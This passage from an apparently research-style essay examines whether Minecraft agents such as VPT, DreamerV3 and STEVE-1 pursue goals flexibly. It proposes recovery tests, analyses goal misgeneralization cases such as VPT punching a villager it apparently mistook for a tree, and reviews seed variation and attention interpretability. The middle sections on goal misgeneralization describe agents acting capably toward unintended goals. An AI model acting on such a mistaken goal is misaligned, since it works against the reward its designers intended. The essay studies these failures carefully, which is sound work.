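DreamerV3 would probably fail this test, because it doesn't compare possible futures as it plays. The tester could then let it train in imagination, with no further play, starting from stored moments in the forest and using the world model that had learned the new recipe. If it then began to collect the fourth log, the new recipe would have changed its preparation before the extra log had brought any reward in the real game.

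## Setbacks: whether agents recover what they have lost

An agent that fails after a recipe changes may not know the new recipe. Taking an item away avoids this problem, because an agent that has already made a crafting table has shown that it can make one. If it doesn't replace a lost table, not knowing the recipe is unlikely to be the reason.

### Why recovery can be a sign of a goal

Psychologists and philosophers have long treated it as a sign of a goal when an agent keeps trying different ways to reach the same result. A dog that wants to get out of a garden may push at the gate, try to squeeze through the hedge and then dig under the fence. These movements have little in common except that each would get the dog out, so that result seems to explain them.

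Persistence alone is weaker evidence of goal pursuit, because a policy that only reacts to its inventory will also replace a lost pickaxe, regardless of what the pickaxe is for. The Crafter agent with no memory seems to have relied on its inventory in this way.

Baker and colleagues saw something similar in the version of VPT that took captions. They gave it a crafting window and various materials and told it what to make, but the instruction had no significant effect on what it crafted. When they asked for a wooden pickaxe and it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one, which is what most players would make with those materials. An agent like this would probably replace a lost stone pickaxe even if it didn't need one to follow its instructions.

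How much a recovery should change an observer's mind depends on how likely each kind of agent was to recover:

odds after = odds before × P(recovery | flexible pursuit) / P(recovery | learned routine).

If similar losses were common in training, the two probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.7, and a recovery would hardly change the odds. For a loss that never happened in training, they might be 0.6 and 0.05, and a recovery would multiply the odds by 12. Worn-out tools are a common loss. A stone pickaxe breaks after mining about 130 blocks, so an agent that digs a lot gets regular practice at replacing one.

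### A lost crafting table

Suppose an agent is in a mine with a stone pickaxe and wants a diamond. It still needs a furnace and an iron pickaxe, which it can make only at a crafting table, and it no longer has its table. It can go back for the table, make another from four planks (one log), or carry on as if it still had one and try to make a furnace in the inventory's small crafting grid, which never works.

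The best choice depends on the situation. The estimates below assume that walking one block takes about 4.65 actions, picking up a table 80, chopping a log 60 and crafting a table 60. They include the walk back to the mine but ignore climbing.

| Situation | Going back | Making another | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 10 blocks away, no wood, nearest tree 60 blocks away | 170 actions | 680 actions | Go back |
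| Table 60 blocks away, four planks in the inventory | 640 | 60 | Make another |
| Table 60 blocks away, no wood, nearest tree 10 blocks away | 640 | 210 | Get wood and make another |
| Table destroyed, no wood, nearest tree 60 blocks away | Impossible | 680 | Get wood and make another |
| Target is iron ore instead of a diamond | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Carry on |

Carrying on is right in the last case because a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore without any help from a table.

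A policy can choose correctly in any one of these cases by following a simple rule. One that makes a table whenever it has planks and no table would choose correctly with four planks in its inventory, and one that walks to any tree it sees would choose correctly when a tree is close. To choose correctly in all five cases, a policy has to respond to the distances, its materials and the target.

An agent may also fail to go back because it has forgotten where the table is. STEVE-1's memory covers about six seconds, and the VPT pickaxe agent was trained on stretches of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. To get a diamond, an agent with such a short memory would have to make another table unless the old one was in view. The tester also has to allow for timing, since an agent could sensibly mine some iron ore before dealing with the missing table.

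### What losses the agents met in training

VPT's native interface makes it easy to lose items. One key drops a single item from the player's hand, and pressing it with the control key drops the whole stack. MineRL's simplified controls have no drop command.

During VPT's reinforcement learning, as in free play, an agent that died lost its items and continued the episode from near its starting point. Baker and colleagues left the network's memory intact after a death so that the agent could "remember the fact that it has died and act accordingly".

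The VPT pickaxe agent therefore had practice at starting again, but the rewards gave it little reason to do so after a late death. Except for diamonds and diamond pickaxes, it was rewarded for only a limited number of each item, apparently over the whole episode, so making a second iron pickaxe earned nothing in itself. An agent that died after making one would have to repeat most of the chain before it could mine a diamond. Proficient players take 2,790 actions just to make stone tools, and VPT's discount factor reduces a reward that far away to about 6% of its value.

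An agent that respawns near its starting point with an empty inventory sees much the same thing as at the beginning of any episode, so it might start again by chopping a tree whether it is flexible or following a routine. Running back to the place of death would better distinguish the two, because a normal opening doesn't involve going back for dropped items, which stay on the ground for five minutes. But people in online videos do run back for their things, so VPT could have copied this too.

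DreamerV3's episodes ended when it died, so it never practised continuing a game in which it had already made progress. Training did teach it to avoid dying, because death lost it any reward it could still have earned, in addition to the small penalty for lost health.

Hafner and colleagues' agent could lose tools to wear, but it was rewarded for each item only once per episode, so replacing a tool was useful only for the new items it led to. An agent that lost a stone pickaxe early on could still earn rewards for iron ore, an ingot and an iron pickaxe. Once it had made the iron pickaxe, the only reward left was for the diamond, which even the fully trained agent obtained in just 0.4% of episodes. Training therefore gave it very little incentive to replace a lost iron pickaxe.

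DreamerV3 can detect a loss more easily than VPT. It has its current item counts and a record of the largest number it has held of each item, so a current count below that record means it has lost or used something. VPT has only the screen, which shows nine inventory slots until the agent opens the menu.

A tester could check whether DreamerV3 responds to its current inventory or to its record of the largest numbers it has held. Late in an episode, the tester would empty the inventory and move the agent back to the starting point, but leave the record unchanged. A policy that relies on the inventory would chop wood, while one that relies on the record would keep looking for diamonds with its bare hands. If the agent did neither, the unfamiliar combination might have disrupted the policy, so the tester should also try resetting the record.

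### Signs of recovery in VPT's play

Baker and colleagues describe the VPT pickaxe agent returning to its crafting tables and burning wooden pickaxes, but they do not report how often it did either. Returning to a table shows that the agent could sometimes use something it had left behind. The evidence of recovery would be stronger if the table had been out of sight and the agent had passed up a chance to make a new one.

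An agent that burns its wooden pickaxe causes the loss itself. If its rule were to replace any tool missing from its inventory, it would then make another wooden pickaxe. If it replaced lost iron pickaxes but not the burned wooden one, that rule could not explain its behaviour. A tester could check this by counting the tools the agent makes after each one it burns or breaks.

The agent did little to prepare for losses. The researchers offered rewards for collecting three spare logs, partly so that the agent could make a new crafting table or more sticks, but it rarely collected them.

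Discounting may explain why. An extra log earns 1/8 of a point and takes at least 60 actions, and a delay of 60 actions reduces the value of all later rewards by about 6%. If the discounted rewards still ahead are worth more than about 2.1 points, the agent scores better by skipping the log. They could plausibly exceed that early in an episode, when the planks, sticks, table and wooden pickaxe are worth four points together and are all close. Spare wood would also give some protection against later losses, but apparently not enough to change what the agent learned to do.

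### A planner that learns its way past a failed step

Some systems have an explicit procedure for noticing that a step has failed. Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, describe one for a grid game inspired by Minecraft, in which an agent has to make a pogo stick from sticks, planks and rubber. To get rubber from a tree it needs a tree-tap, which it makes at a crafting table. A planning program starts with a list of possible steps, each with the conditions it requires and the effects it should have, and works out a sequence that leads to the pogo stick. The agent then proceeds as follows:

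1. It carries out a step and checks whether the expected effects have occurred.
2. If they haven't, it looks for a policy it has previously learned for that failed step.
3. If it has none, it trains one by reinforcement learning, with extra encouragement to try new objects, new actions and the step that failed.
4. Once the new policy has produced the missing effects, or reached a later point from which the goal is still possible, the agent returns to its plan.

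In the main example, the agent's usual way of getting rubber no longer works because it now has to place the tap in front of a new kind of tree. It learns a new policy of standing one block from the tree, placing the tap and extracting the rubber. Goel and colleagues report that their method needs less practice than reinforcement learning methods that transfer what an agent learned in the original game.

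This example involves altered rules, but the same procedure would apply to a lost tool. If the tree-tap vanished, the step that needs it would fail. The planner already has the steps for making another and could plan again from the current inventory. As published, however, the main procedure plans only once, at the start, and uses reinforcement learning when a step fails, so the agent would have to learn by trial and error to repeat a step that its planner could have supplied.

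The planner keeps the goal fixed while reinforcement learning finds a new way past the obstacle. The whole system can therefore reach its goal in different ways, even though the newly trained policy may contain no information about pogo sticks.

### Repairing a plan after failed attempts

*MineEvolve* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that learns from failed attempts without retraining any network. A language model writes the plan and STEVE-1 carries out its steps. A monitor records whether each step succeeded, what changed in the inventory, what kind of failure occurred and whether the agent was making progress. After repeated failures or a stall, the language model turns these records into a "remedy", a description of when a problem arises and how to respond, and then rewrites the unfinished part of the plan.

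For example, if the agent can't craft a tool because it has no crafting table, the system adds a step to get or place one. If the agent keeps walking into a bank of earth on its way to a tree, the system has it dig through the earth first. The system stores useful remedies and successful sequences of steps for later episodes.

On 70 tasks, STEVE-1 alone succeeded 7.3% of the time, while the full system, with Qwen3.5-Plus as its language model, succeeded 52.5% of the time. Much of this difference comes from having a plan at all, since DEPS, an older planning system, reached 29.3% with the same controller and language model.

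Changing how much the monitor reports gives a better measure of what the system gains from its failures. The table shows success rates on the 42 hardest tasks.

| Information about each attempt | Iron | Redstone | Diamond | Armour | All 42 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 42.4% | 24.7% | 10.3% | 18.4% | 27.1% |
| Written reflection on the whole attempt | 46.9% | 26.8% | 11.9% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
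| Detailed record of each step | 55.8% | 31.2% | 17.1% | 27.6% | 37.1% |

All three versions used the same controller and the same conditions for replanning, so knowing what had gone wrong, rather than only that something had, raised the success rate by about ten percentage points.

The stored experience also helped in later episodes. On hard tasks reserved for testing, the success rate rose from 25.1% with an empty store to 35.0% after 400 episodes of practice. The store then contained 143 successful procedures and 191 remedies.

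These rates measure task completion, not recovery from setbacks. An agent that avoids mistakes by planning better from the start would score as well as one that makes mistakes and corrects them. The experiments also did not deliberately remove items. A direct measure of recovery would be the share of lost items that the agent replaced or found a way to do without.

The monitor might even overlook some losses because of how it measures progress:

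p = λₓ Var(x) / [εₓ + Var(x)] + λᵥ ‖Δv‖ / [εᵥ + ‖Δv‖] + λ_g p_goal.

Here Var(x) measures how much the agent's position varied during the step, and ‖Δv‖ adds up the sizes of all changes in its inventory. The term p_goal is progress on the step, the λs are weights and the εs are constants. The system treats an unfinished step as stalled when p falls below a threshold. As written, the formula counts lost items as progress as well as gained ones, so an agent that died and dropped everything could raise its score. The separate record of failure types may catch such cases.

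This system's recoveries depend mostly on the monitor and the language model. STEVE-1, the controller, completed no golden, redstone, diamond or armour tasks on its own. The successes therefore suggest that the whole system can repair a plan, but they are little evidence that the controller itself pursues the goal after a loss.

### A test of recovery

The VPT pickaxe agent would be a good subject for a controlled test because no planner supplies its steps. A tester could save 200 games, including the network's memory, one minute after the agent makes an iron pickaxe, when it has probably left the crafting menu. The tester would then add a crafting table and enough materials to replace either an iron or a stone pickaxe to each game, and run three copies of each.

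In one copy, the tester removes the iron pickaxe, which the agent needs for diamonds. In another, the tester removes the stone pickaxe, which it no longer needs. The third copy keeps both. Both pickaxes should occupy visible slots, so that the agent can see when one is missing. If r is the share of copies in which the agent makes a given pickaxe during the next two minutes, the result is

D = (r_iron, removed − r_iron, intact) − (r_stone, removed − r_stone, intact).

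Subtracting the rates for intact copies corrects for pickaxes the agent would have made anyway. D would be near zero if the agent replaced whatever was missing, and positive if it mainly replaced the useful tool. With 200 games, chance would rarely move D by more than about 17 percentage points.

A positive D could still reflect a habit, because the agent may have earned rewards for diamonds in training after replacing worn-out iron pickaxes. The tester would therefore need to compare it with an agent trained from the same early-game model with the same rewards, except those for diamonds and diamond pickaxes. That agent would have little reason to replace an iron pickaxe, beyond habits copied from people.

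The tester should also vary the easiest way to get a replacement. Some copies could have iron ingots, others only iron ore and a furnace, and others a spare iron pickaxe in a nearby chest. The agent would rarely have found a spare pickaxe in a chest during training.

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The agent replaces neither pickaxe | A fixed sequence, or a failure to notice the loss |
| It replaces both about equally | A reaction to missing items |
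| It mainly replaces the iron pickaxe, but so does the comparison agent | A habit that does not depend on diamonds |
| It replaces the iron pickaxe more often than the comparison agent, but always in the same way | A habit that the diamond rewards strengthened |
| It does so by whichever means is easiest, including the chest | Flexible subgoal pursuit |

For a system with a planner, the tester should run each case with plan repair on and again with it off. If the system replaces the pickaxe only when repair is on, the controller did not recover by itself.

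## Staged scenes and repeated training runs: what the agent is aiming at

Researchers can give an agent an item it normally has to work for and see whether it skips that work. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues did this with the VPT pickaxe agent, and also put it in scenes it is unlikely to have seen in training. They offer the results as anecdotes, like stories of surprising animal behaviour, not as proof of how the agent works.

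### A tree or a diamond

In one scene, the agent started with an iron pickaxe and had a tree and diamond ore within reach. It chopped the tree in the first run and mined the ore in the second. During training, the reward for a diamond had been about 20 times the reward for a log.

Choosing the tree looks like routine behaviour, but it is at most a small mistake. The agent had trained to make a diamond pickaxe, which also takes wood, and it could have collected both the logs and the diamond, so the choice affected only their order. The agent usually starts an episode by chopping four logs, which takes about 240 actions. With VPT's discount factor, delaying the diamond that long reduces its value of 8/3 points by about 0.57, so an agent that maximised its discounted reward would mine the ore first.

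Two runs are also too few to show how often the agent goes to the tree. Its actions are partly random, so the same scene can end differently each time. One result of each kind is compatible with a policy that chooses the tree 1% of the time or 99% of the time.

The run with the ore does count against a stronger claim by Cai and colleagues, that this agent looks for trees first wherever it is placed. A single exception shows that this isn't always true.

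### The logs it dropped

Jucys and colleagues also asked what prompts the agent to make a crafting table. It might do so after chopping for a while, or when it sees the top log of a tree from below. To find out, they started the agent with enough logs for a table.

On the first try, the agent ran around, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse, dropped them and went off to find trees. The researchers had not been recording, and it took them more than 500 episodes to get the same behavior on video. In most of the other episodes, the agent used the logs for crafting and went on with the task.

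The episodes in which the agent used the logs it was given are much better evidence of how it works than the episode in which it dropped them. The dropped logs make a better story because they seem to show an agent so attached to its routine that it discards wood and then goes to chop more, while using the logs is what anyone would expect. But if the agent dropped the logs 1% of the time, a run of 500 episodes without a repeat would occur only about once in 150 attempts, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. An agent whose routine had to begin with chopping would have failed in most episodes.

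Seeing something so rare on the first try was lucky, but less lucky than it sounds, because the researchers staged several scenes and would have noticed any strange behaviour in any of them.

The failure may have been a slip of the mouse during ordinary crafting rather than a return to routine. In Minecraft, a player who picks up an item in the inventory and clicks outside the window drops it, so such a slip would look just like what the researchers saw. With the logs gone, finding a tree would be a reasonable next step, although picking up the dropped logs would be quicker.

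The agent usually starts crafting if it already has the logs, even when it hasn't chopped anything or seen the top of a tree. This partly answers the researchers' question by ruling out the simplest kind of learned routine, a fixed sequence that always begins at the same step. It doesn't show that the agent crafts in order to get the diamond pickaxe, because a policy that only reacts to its inventory would also skip the chopping.

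### The villager under the leaves

Image-recognition networks often identify an object by something else that tends to appear with it. Jucys and colleagues suspected that VPT might recognise tree trunks by the leaves above them, so they looked for villagers, the game's computer-controlled inhabitants, who happened to be standing under leaves. The agent sometimes attacked these villagers but stopped after they ran away.

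The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager in brown clothes, left leaves and logs above its head, and surrounded it with four invisible blocks so that it could not leave. The agent went up to the villager in most episodes. In about 30% it punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches.

In another version, the agent started at an equal distance from two such villagers. Over roughly 100 runs, it went to each about half the time. In several runs it ignored both and headed for real trees further away, and in one it turned around and left. The 30% figure is therefore an average over runs that went quite differently, in a scene designed to provoke the mistake. The rate would presumably be much lower in an ordinary village, where the villagers can run away.

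When the agent has a real tree directly in front of it, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99%. This suggested a simple fix, blocking any attack with a probability below 99%. In a preliminary trial, the agent stopped hitting the air as it ran around and left the villager alone. It chopped a tree, made a wooden pickaxe and took its crafting table with it. Then, probably because its probability of attacking the ground never reached 99%, it got stuck trying to dig down through the grass and failed the task.

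The trial suggests that the network does not treat a villager exactly like a trunk. If it did, its probability of attacking would have been just as high, and it would have punched the villager. But the agent spares the villager in about 70% of episodes anyway, so a few peaceful runs would be weak evidence. A better measure would be the agent's attack probability in each frame across many episodes with villagers and many with trees.

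### What the label requires

Jucys and colleagues call the killing a case of goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) applies the term when an agent trained with a reward R gets little of that reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′. If the agent gets little reward because it can no longer act capably, it has a capability failure instead.

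Their best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored the coin.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even if the designers specified the reward correctly. The unused coal and the false crafting tables in VPT's training are a different kind of problem, because both earned the agent points.

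Langosco and colleagues also give a formal version. It compares two explanations of τ, a record of what the policy did:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The upper sum runs over goals R that the policy might be pursuing. The lower sum runs over "devices" d, policies that follow some rule without optimising anything. The weight η is the plausibility of each goal or rule before anyone has seen the behaviour. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the test and p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device.

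The researchers calculated both sums for a small grid. They found a 99.99% probability of being an agent for a policy that kept going to where its goal used to be, and 7% for a policy that had memorised one path and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments, as it would in Minecraft.

Even so, under this definition, behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization only if a goal explains it better than a rule does. If VPT hits brown shapes under leaves simply because that sight triggers hitting, it is a device in this sense and has no goal to misgeneralize. Describing the killing as goal misgeneralization therefore assumes that the agent pursues goals, which is the point in dispute.

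The low-reward requirement may not be met either. VPT rewarded the agent only for items and did not penalize it for harming villagers. An agent that spends a few seconds attacking a villager and then finds a tree may end the episode with nearly its usual score.

### A wrong goal or a mistaken perception

If the agent does have a goal, it might be the wrong one, such as hitting trunk-like shapes under leaves. Or the agent might be trying to get logs and have mistaken the villager for a trunk.

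The case for a wrong goal is that the agent attacks the villager competently and doesn't stop. It walks up, aims and keeps landing punches, although none of them makes the cracks that would spread across a log. A person who had mistaken a villager for a tree would notice after the first punch. Training also gave the agent no reason to prefer wood to trunk-like shapes, because the two nearly always appeared together. On this view, the agent was aiming at the shapes all along, and the villager scene revealed it.

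The main evidence that the agent mistook the villager for a tree is what it did afterwards. In one episode, it punched the villager for a few seconds, then looked up and chopped the logs overhead. In another, it attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree, but the inventory was empty. An agent trying to hit villagers would probably also chase the ones that run away. The invisible blocks also kept the agent from getting a closer look. A visualisation of how one of the network's image-processing layers responded to the scene showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree.

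The inventory check is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent may habitually check its inventory after hitting anything. But its turn to the real logs is hard to explain if it was only aiming to hit the villager, so mistaken perception seems the better description.

A further test could borrow from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which checks whether low-scoring agents are pursuing a substitute goal or are just incapable. The paper first confirms that the agents do well in levels where the intended and substitute goals call for the same behaviour, then measures how well they achieve the substitute goal in levels where the two conflict. For VPT, a tester could offer a choice between a villager under leaves and a bare stack of logs in the open. An agent aiming at wood should go to the logs, and one aiming at trunk-like shapes under leaves should go to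 the villager. The tester would first have to present the bare logs alone to make sure that the agent recognises them.

STEVE-1 makes similar mistakes. When Jucys and colleagues told it to chop trees near a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. Village houses contain wood, so the agent may have found a source of logs or mistaken the house for a tree. Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1, prompted with a video of someone punching a cow, may punch whatever animal is nearest. They relate this to goal misgeneralization and say such errors became less common with more training data. An earlier version, asked to look up and punch a tree, often looked up and punched the air, but after training on more data it walked to a tree first.

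### How a colour channel can look like a preference

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. They then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs in which the line was in the way. The agent seemed to be guided more by colour than by shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of this maze to find out why. A digital image stores each colour as amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using only the red values or only the green ones. Both methods work perfectly in training.

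Agents that rely on the red color channel and agents that rely on the green one can behave differently when choosing between a yellow gem and a green line. The green line is hard to see in the red channel, so an agent that relies on red goes to the gem. Both objects are visible in the green channel, so an agent that relies on green can recognize the line by its familiar shape. In a group of 100 agents that differed only in their random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices), many preferred the green line and others preferred the gem. Nearly all still moved through the maze efficiently.

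The channel does not fully explain the agents' choices. Each agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. But much of the apparent colour preference came from an arbitrary detail of how each network detected its target. Ramanauskas and Şimşek still call the result goal misgeneralization, so their use of the term includes errors of perception.

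*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concludes that the known examples conclusively show only behavioural goal misgeneralization, in which a system acts as if it had the wrong goal. It adds that this may be all that matters, since a sufficiently capable system that acts this way is misaligned whatever it represents internally. But whether an agent has the wrong goal or only acts as if it does matters for predicting what happens as agents improve. Better vision should correct an agent that mistakes villagers for trees, whereas an agent with a wrong goal would become better at pursuing it.

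### One hundred and forty versions of VPT

Jucys and colleagues compared themselves to a behavioural biology lab with a single rat. They expected that retraining VPT with other random seeds might produce agents that behaved differently toward the villager.

*MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) used STEVE-1's training procedure to make 140 instruction-following versions of VPT, keeping the training settings fixed and varying only the sources of randomness. The agents were similarly capable at familiar tasks, but in one setting with villagers, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%.

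These are the extremes of a large group, so some of the gap could be luck. If all 140 agents had the same true rate of 25%, results this far apart would not be surprising with 20 episodes per agent, but would be almost impossible with 100. All the agents started from an existing VPT model, and repeating VPT's training too would add another source of differences, which could widen the range.

Some of the training runs differed only in the least significant bit of one of the network's initial weights. Others differed in all their initial random weights and in their random choices of data. The agents from the one-bit runs behaved nearly as differently from one another as the fully randomised agents did.

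An earlier study, *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), found much the same in networks that classify images or predict text. Changing one weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, roughly one part in ten million, made the performance of the resulting networks vary about as much as any other source of randomness did. Each training update depends on the network the previous update produced, so a tiny difference can grow over thousands of updates.

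Experiments with language models suggest why one kind of behaviour can vary as much as it does in the villager results while competence at familiar tasks hardly changes. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times to solve arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

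Feng and colleagues found that the behaviours that varied most across training runs were those that training had left open. One test used a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question." When the training examples contained the phrase but nothing determined when to use it, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

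VPT's training taught the agent what to do with logs, since crafting them led to nearly all the rewards, but not what to do about a motionless villager under leaves. If Feng and colleagues' finding carries over to Minecraft, retrained copies of the pickaxe agent would probably also craft the logs they were given, but they could treat the villager quite differently.

### How many agents a test needs

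Running one agent for more episodes gives a more precise estimate of what that agent does, but not of what its training method tends to produce. Suppose a tester trains K agents and runs each for n episodes. The standard error of the estimated average rate for the method is

SE = √(σ²/K + w/(Kn)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rates of different agents, and w is the average variance of a single episode's result within one agent. Only the second term shrinks as n grows.

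Suppose the average killing rate is 30% and σ is 12 percentage points, which makes w about 0.2. With 1,000 episodes from one agent, the standard error is about 12 points. Splitting those episodes evenly among 20 agents reduces it to about 3 points, but the tester then has to train 20 agents. That is far more practical with STEVE-1's training, which takes much less compute than VPT's reinforcement learning.

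Even a sample of 20 agents could miss rare cases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line and then gave them a choice between a white gem and a yellow line. Only one strongly preferred the gem while remaining highly capable.

A single agent is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. VPT shows that this kind of training can produce an agent that uses the logs it has been given, and one that beats a villager to death, but not that it usually produces either. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents behaved consistently across several random seeds, but when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, agents from otherwise identical training runs behaved differently from one another.

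This affects most tests of flexible subgoal pursuit, because they deliberately use situations where training did not settle what the agent would do. The recovery test, for instance, compares the VPT pickaxe agent with one trained without rewards for diamonds. If only the first replaced a lost iron pickaxe, the diamond rewards might be the reason, but two agents trained with the same rewards could also differ that much. To attribute the difference to the rewards, the tester would need several agents of each kind, and the two groups would have to differ much more from each other than the agents within each group do.

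## Inside the network: how VPT keeps its place in a long task

OpenAI released VPT's network publicly, so researchers can look for subgoals in its workings as well as its behaviour. Much of this research starts from a puzzle about memory. When the VPT pickaxe agent succeeds, it takes three to ten minutes (3,600 to 12,000 frames) to make a diamond pickaxe, but its network attends to only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. By the time it smelts iron, it can no longer attend to the frames in which it chopped its first tree, yet it usually goes on to the right step.

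*Interpretability in Action* compares the agent to Clive Wearing, a musician who could still play long piano pieces after amnesia left him with about seven seconds of memory.

### How far back the network can reach

Each new frame passes through an image-processing network and then through four transformer layers. In each layer, the current frame produces a query q, and every frame in memory has a stored key k and value v. The layer gives frame i the weight

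wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

and outputs the weighted average Σ wᵢvᵢ. (This leaves out a scaling factor and an adjustment for how long ago each frame occurred.) Frames whose keys match the query closely therefore contribute most. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which make this calculation separately, so the network can select past frames in 64 different ways at once. As *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023) explains, the memory consists of the keys and values from the past 128 steps, and only the current frame acts as a query.

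The network can use information from more than 6.4 seconds ago, because a value stored in the second layer already contains information that the first layer gathered from older frames, and the same is true of the layers above. With four layers, information can survive for at most about 4 × 6.4 seconds, or 26 seconds. Information about anything older has to come from the game itself, for example from a stone pickaxe in the inventory. The network's internal state can therefore help the agent through a stage of the task, but it can't record the whole task.

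### Reading progress from the screen

The simplest explanation for how VPT keeps its place in a long task is that it reads its progress from the items it can see. If the row of slots at the bottom of the screen contains a stone pickaxe but no iron one, the next step is probably to look for iron ore.

Jucys and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They found that the agent still performs well when they move items to different slots, or to parts of the inventory that are visible only when the menu is open. They infer that it probably also uses its memory of past frames.

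The agent could combine the two methods by opening its inventory from time to time. It has to open a menu to craft anyway, and it normally checks its inventory after chopping a tree. Each time, the network sees everything the agent is carrying and can retain some of it for several seconds. The surroundings also give clues, since an agent in a stone tunnel has almost certainly finished with its wooden pickaxe.

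To see which earlier frames the network uses, Jucys and colleagues plotted the attention weights over the first 1,000 frames of an episode, as the agent progressed from chopping a tree to making a stone pickaxe. Together, the heads always gave weight to the last three or four frames. They also repeatedly gave weight to a few older "key-frames", such as the moment a block of dirt or cobblestone broke, or the message that appears after a player makes a stone pickaxe. Just after the agent placed a crafting table, many heads gave most weight to earlier frames showing the inventory menu.

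The researchers speculate that the recent frames describe what the agent is doing and the key-frames help it recognise which part of the task it has reached. An attention weight shows which frame a head draws on, but not what information the head takes from it or whether that information affects the next action. Some patterns may have little to do with the task. One head gives most weight to every fourth frame, and did so even when the researchers showed the network the same image 1,000 times. The agent's arm repeats its swing every four frames when it attacks, so the head may have picked up that rhythm in training.

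A head in the last layer is more relevant to subgoals. Its output changes to a distinctive pattern just after the agent finishes one part of the task and needs a crafting table for the next. The agent then selects the table, jumps, places the table underneath itself and opens it, and the pattern stops. The pattern recurs at several stages of the episode, whenever the agent needs the crafting table's menu.

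This pattern could represent the subgoal of getting to a crafting table, or it could be a signal that accompanies a practised series of movements, since the agent appears to get to its table in much the same way each time. An experimenter could test this by looking for the pattern when the agent has lost its table and has to chop wood for another. If the pattern began before the chopping and lasted until the new table was open, it would be tracking the result rather than the movements.

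### What happens when the memory changes

Jucys and colleagues tested how much VPT relies on memory by resetting its memory at every step, so that the network had only the current frame to work from. The agent could barely run to a tree and chop one log, and it could not craft anything.

This shows that VPT depends on its memory, but not that it uses the memory to keep its place in the task. Dragging an item across a menu takes a series of small mouse movements, and an agent that retains none of them may fail even if it can select the right item to craft. The reset also puts the network in a condition it encountered in training only at the start of its memory. By contrast, the Crafter agent that played well without a memory had trained without one. A better test would shorten VPT's memory gradually. If VPT could still use the menus with ten frames of memory but crafted the wrong tools, the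 older frames would be helping it keep its place.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced 128 frames with plain red images, starting at frame 150, when the agent was looking at a tree. After the normal picture returned, the probability of attacking rose to nearly 100% within a few frames. The probabilities for moving the camera took much longer to recover.

The tree was still in view, so the agent didn't need to remember what it had been doing. A similar interruption just after the agent makes a stone pickaxe would reveal more, especially if the experimenter hid the pickaxe in the part of the inventory visible only with the menu open. The red period would also have to last about 512 frames, because 128 frames completely clear only the first layer, and the higher layers can still hold traces of what came before.

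Jucys and colleagues also replaced the 50th frame of an episode with a misleading image, a view of the open inventory from frame 316, and left everything else unchanged. One head in the first layer then gave nearly all its weight to the inserted frame for most of the time that frame stayed in memory. Small effects on the agent's action probabilities lasted longer than 128 frames, as one would expect if the higher layers pass information on.

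These later effects were only about 0.1%. If that means a tenth of a percentage point, it would change about one action in 1,000, or one every 50 seconds of play. So the results give little evidence that the network retained much information from this frame beyond its usual window. But the frame came from a later stage of the episode and conflicted with everything around it, so the information may not have been useful to the network. The experiment doesn't measure how much the agent retains from its own inventory checks.

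### Removing parts of the network

In *Mining the Diamond Miner*, Joseph, Zholus and colleagues (2023) tested whether each attention head in VPT matters by ablating the heads one at a time, which meant replacing a head's output with its average. Ablating one head in the first layer had a large effect on the network's score for attacking relative to its scores for other actions, but the agent completed its tasks about as well without that head.

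Jucys and colleagues removed smaller pieces, the individual outputs of each head. They recorded a 300-frame episode in which the agent attacked the villager under the leaves and then chopped the logs above it. For every frame, they set each of the 8,192 outputs (128 from each of the 64 heads) to zero in turn and measured the change in the probability of attacking. The most influential outputs in the first layer belonged to the head that Joseph and colleagues had identified. But removing any single output made a noticeable difference only when the agent was uncertain whether to attack.

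Part of this result may come from how the researchers measured the change. When a probability is near 100%, even a large change in the network's underlying score hardly changes it. Jucys and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the analysis with log probabilities, and found almost the same pattern. However, log probabilities are just as insensitive near 100%. If the probability of attacking falls from 99.99% to 99.9%, its logarithm changes by only 0.0009, while the log odds, log [p / (1 − p)], fall by 2.3. Repeating the analysis with log odds would show whether the single outputs really have no effect when the agent is confident.

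The agent's decision to attack a tree doesn't depend on one output. Several parts of the network probably support it at once, which would explain why the agent can lose a whole head and still finish its tasks. Jucys and colleagues point out that studies of language models have made more progress by removing connections between heads, a method their own study did not try. They also measured attacking over 15 seconds, so their results cannot show which parts of the network determine what the agent does after it has a stone pickaxe.

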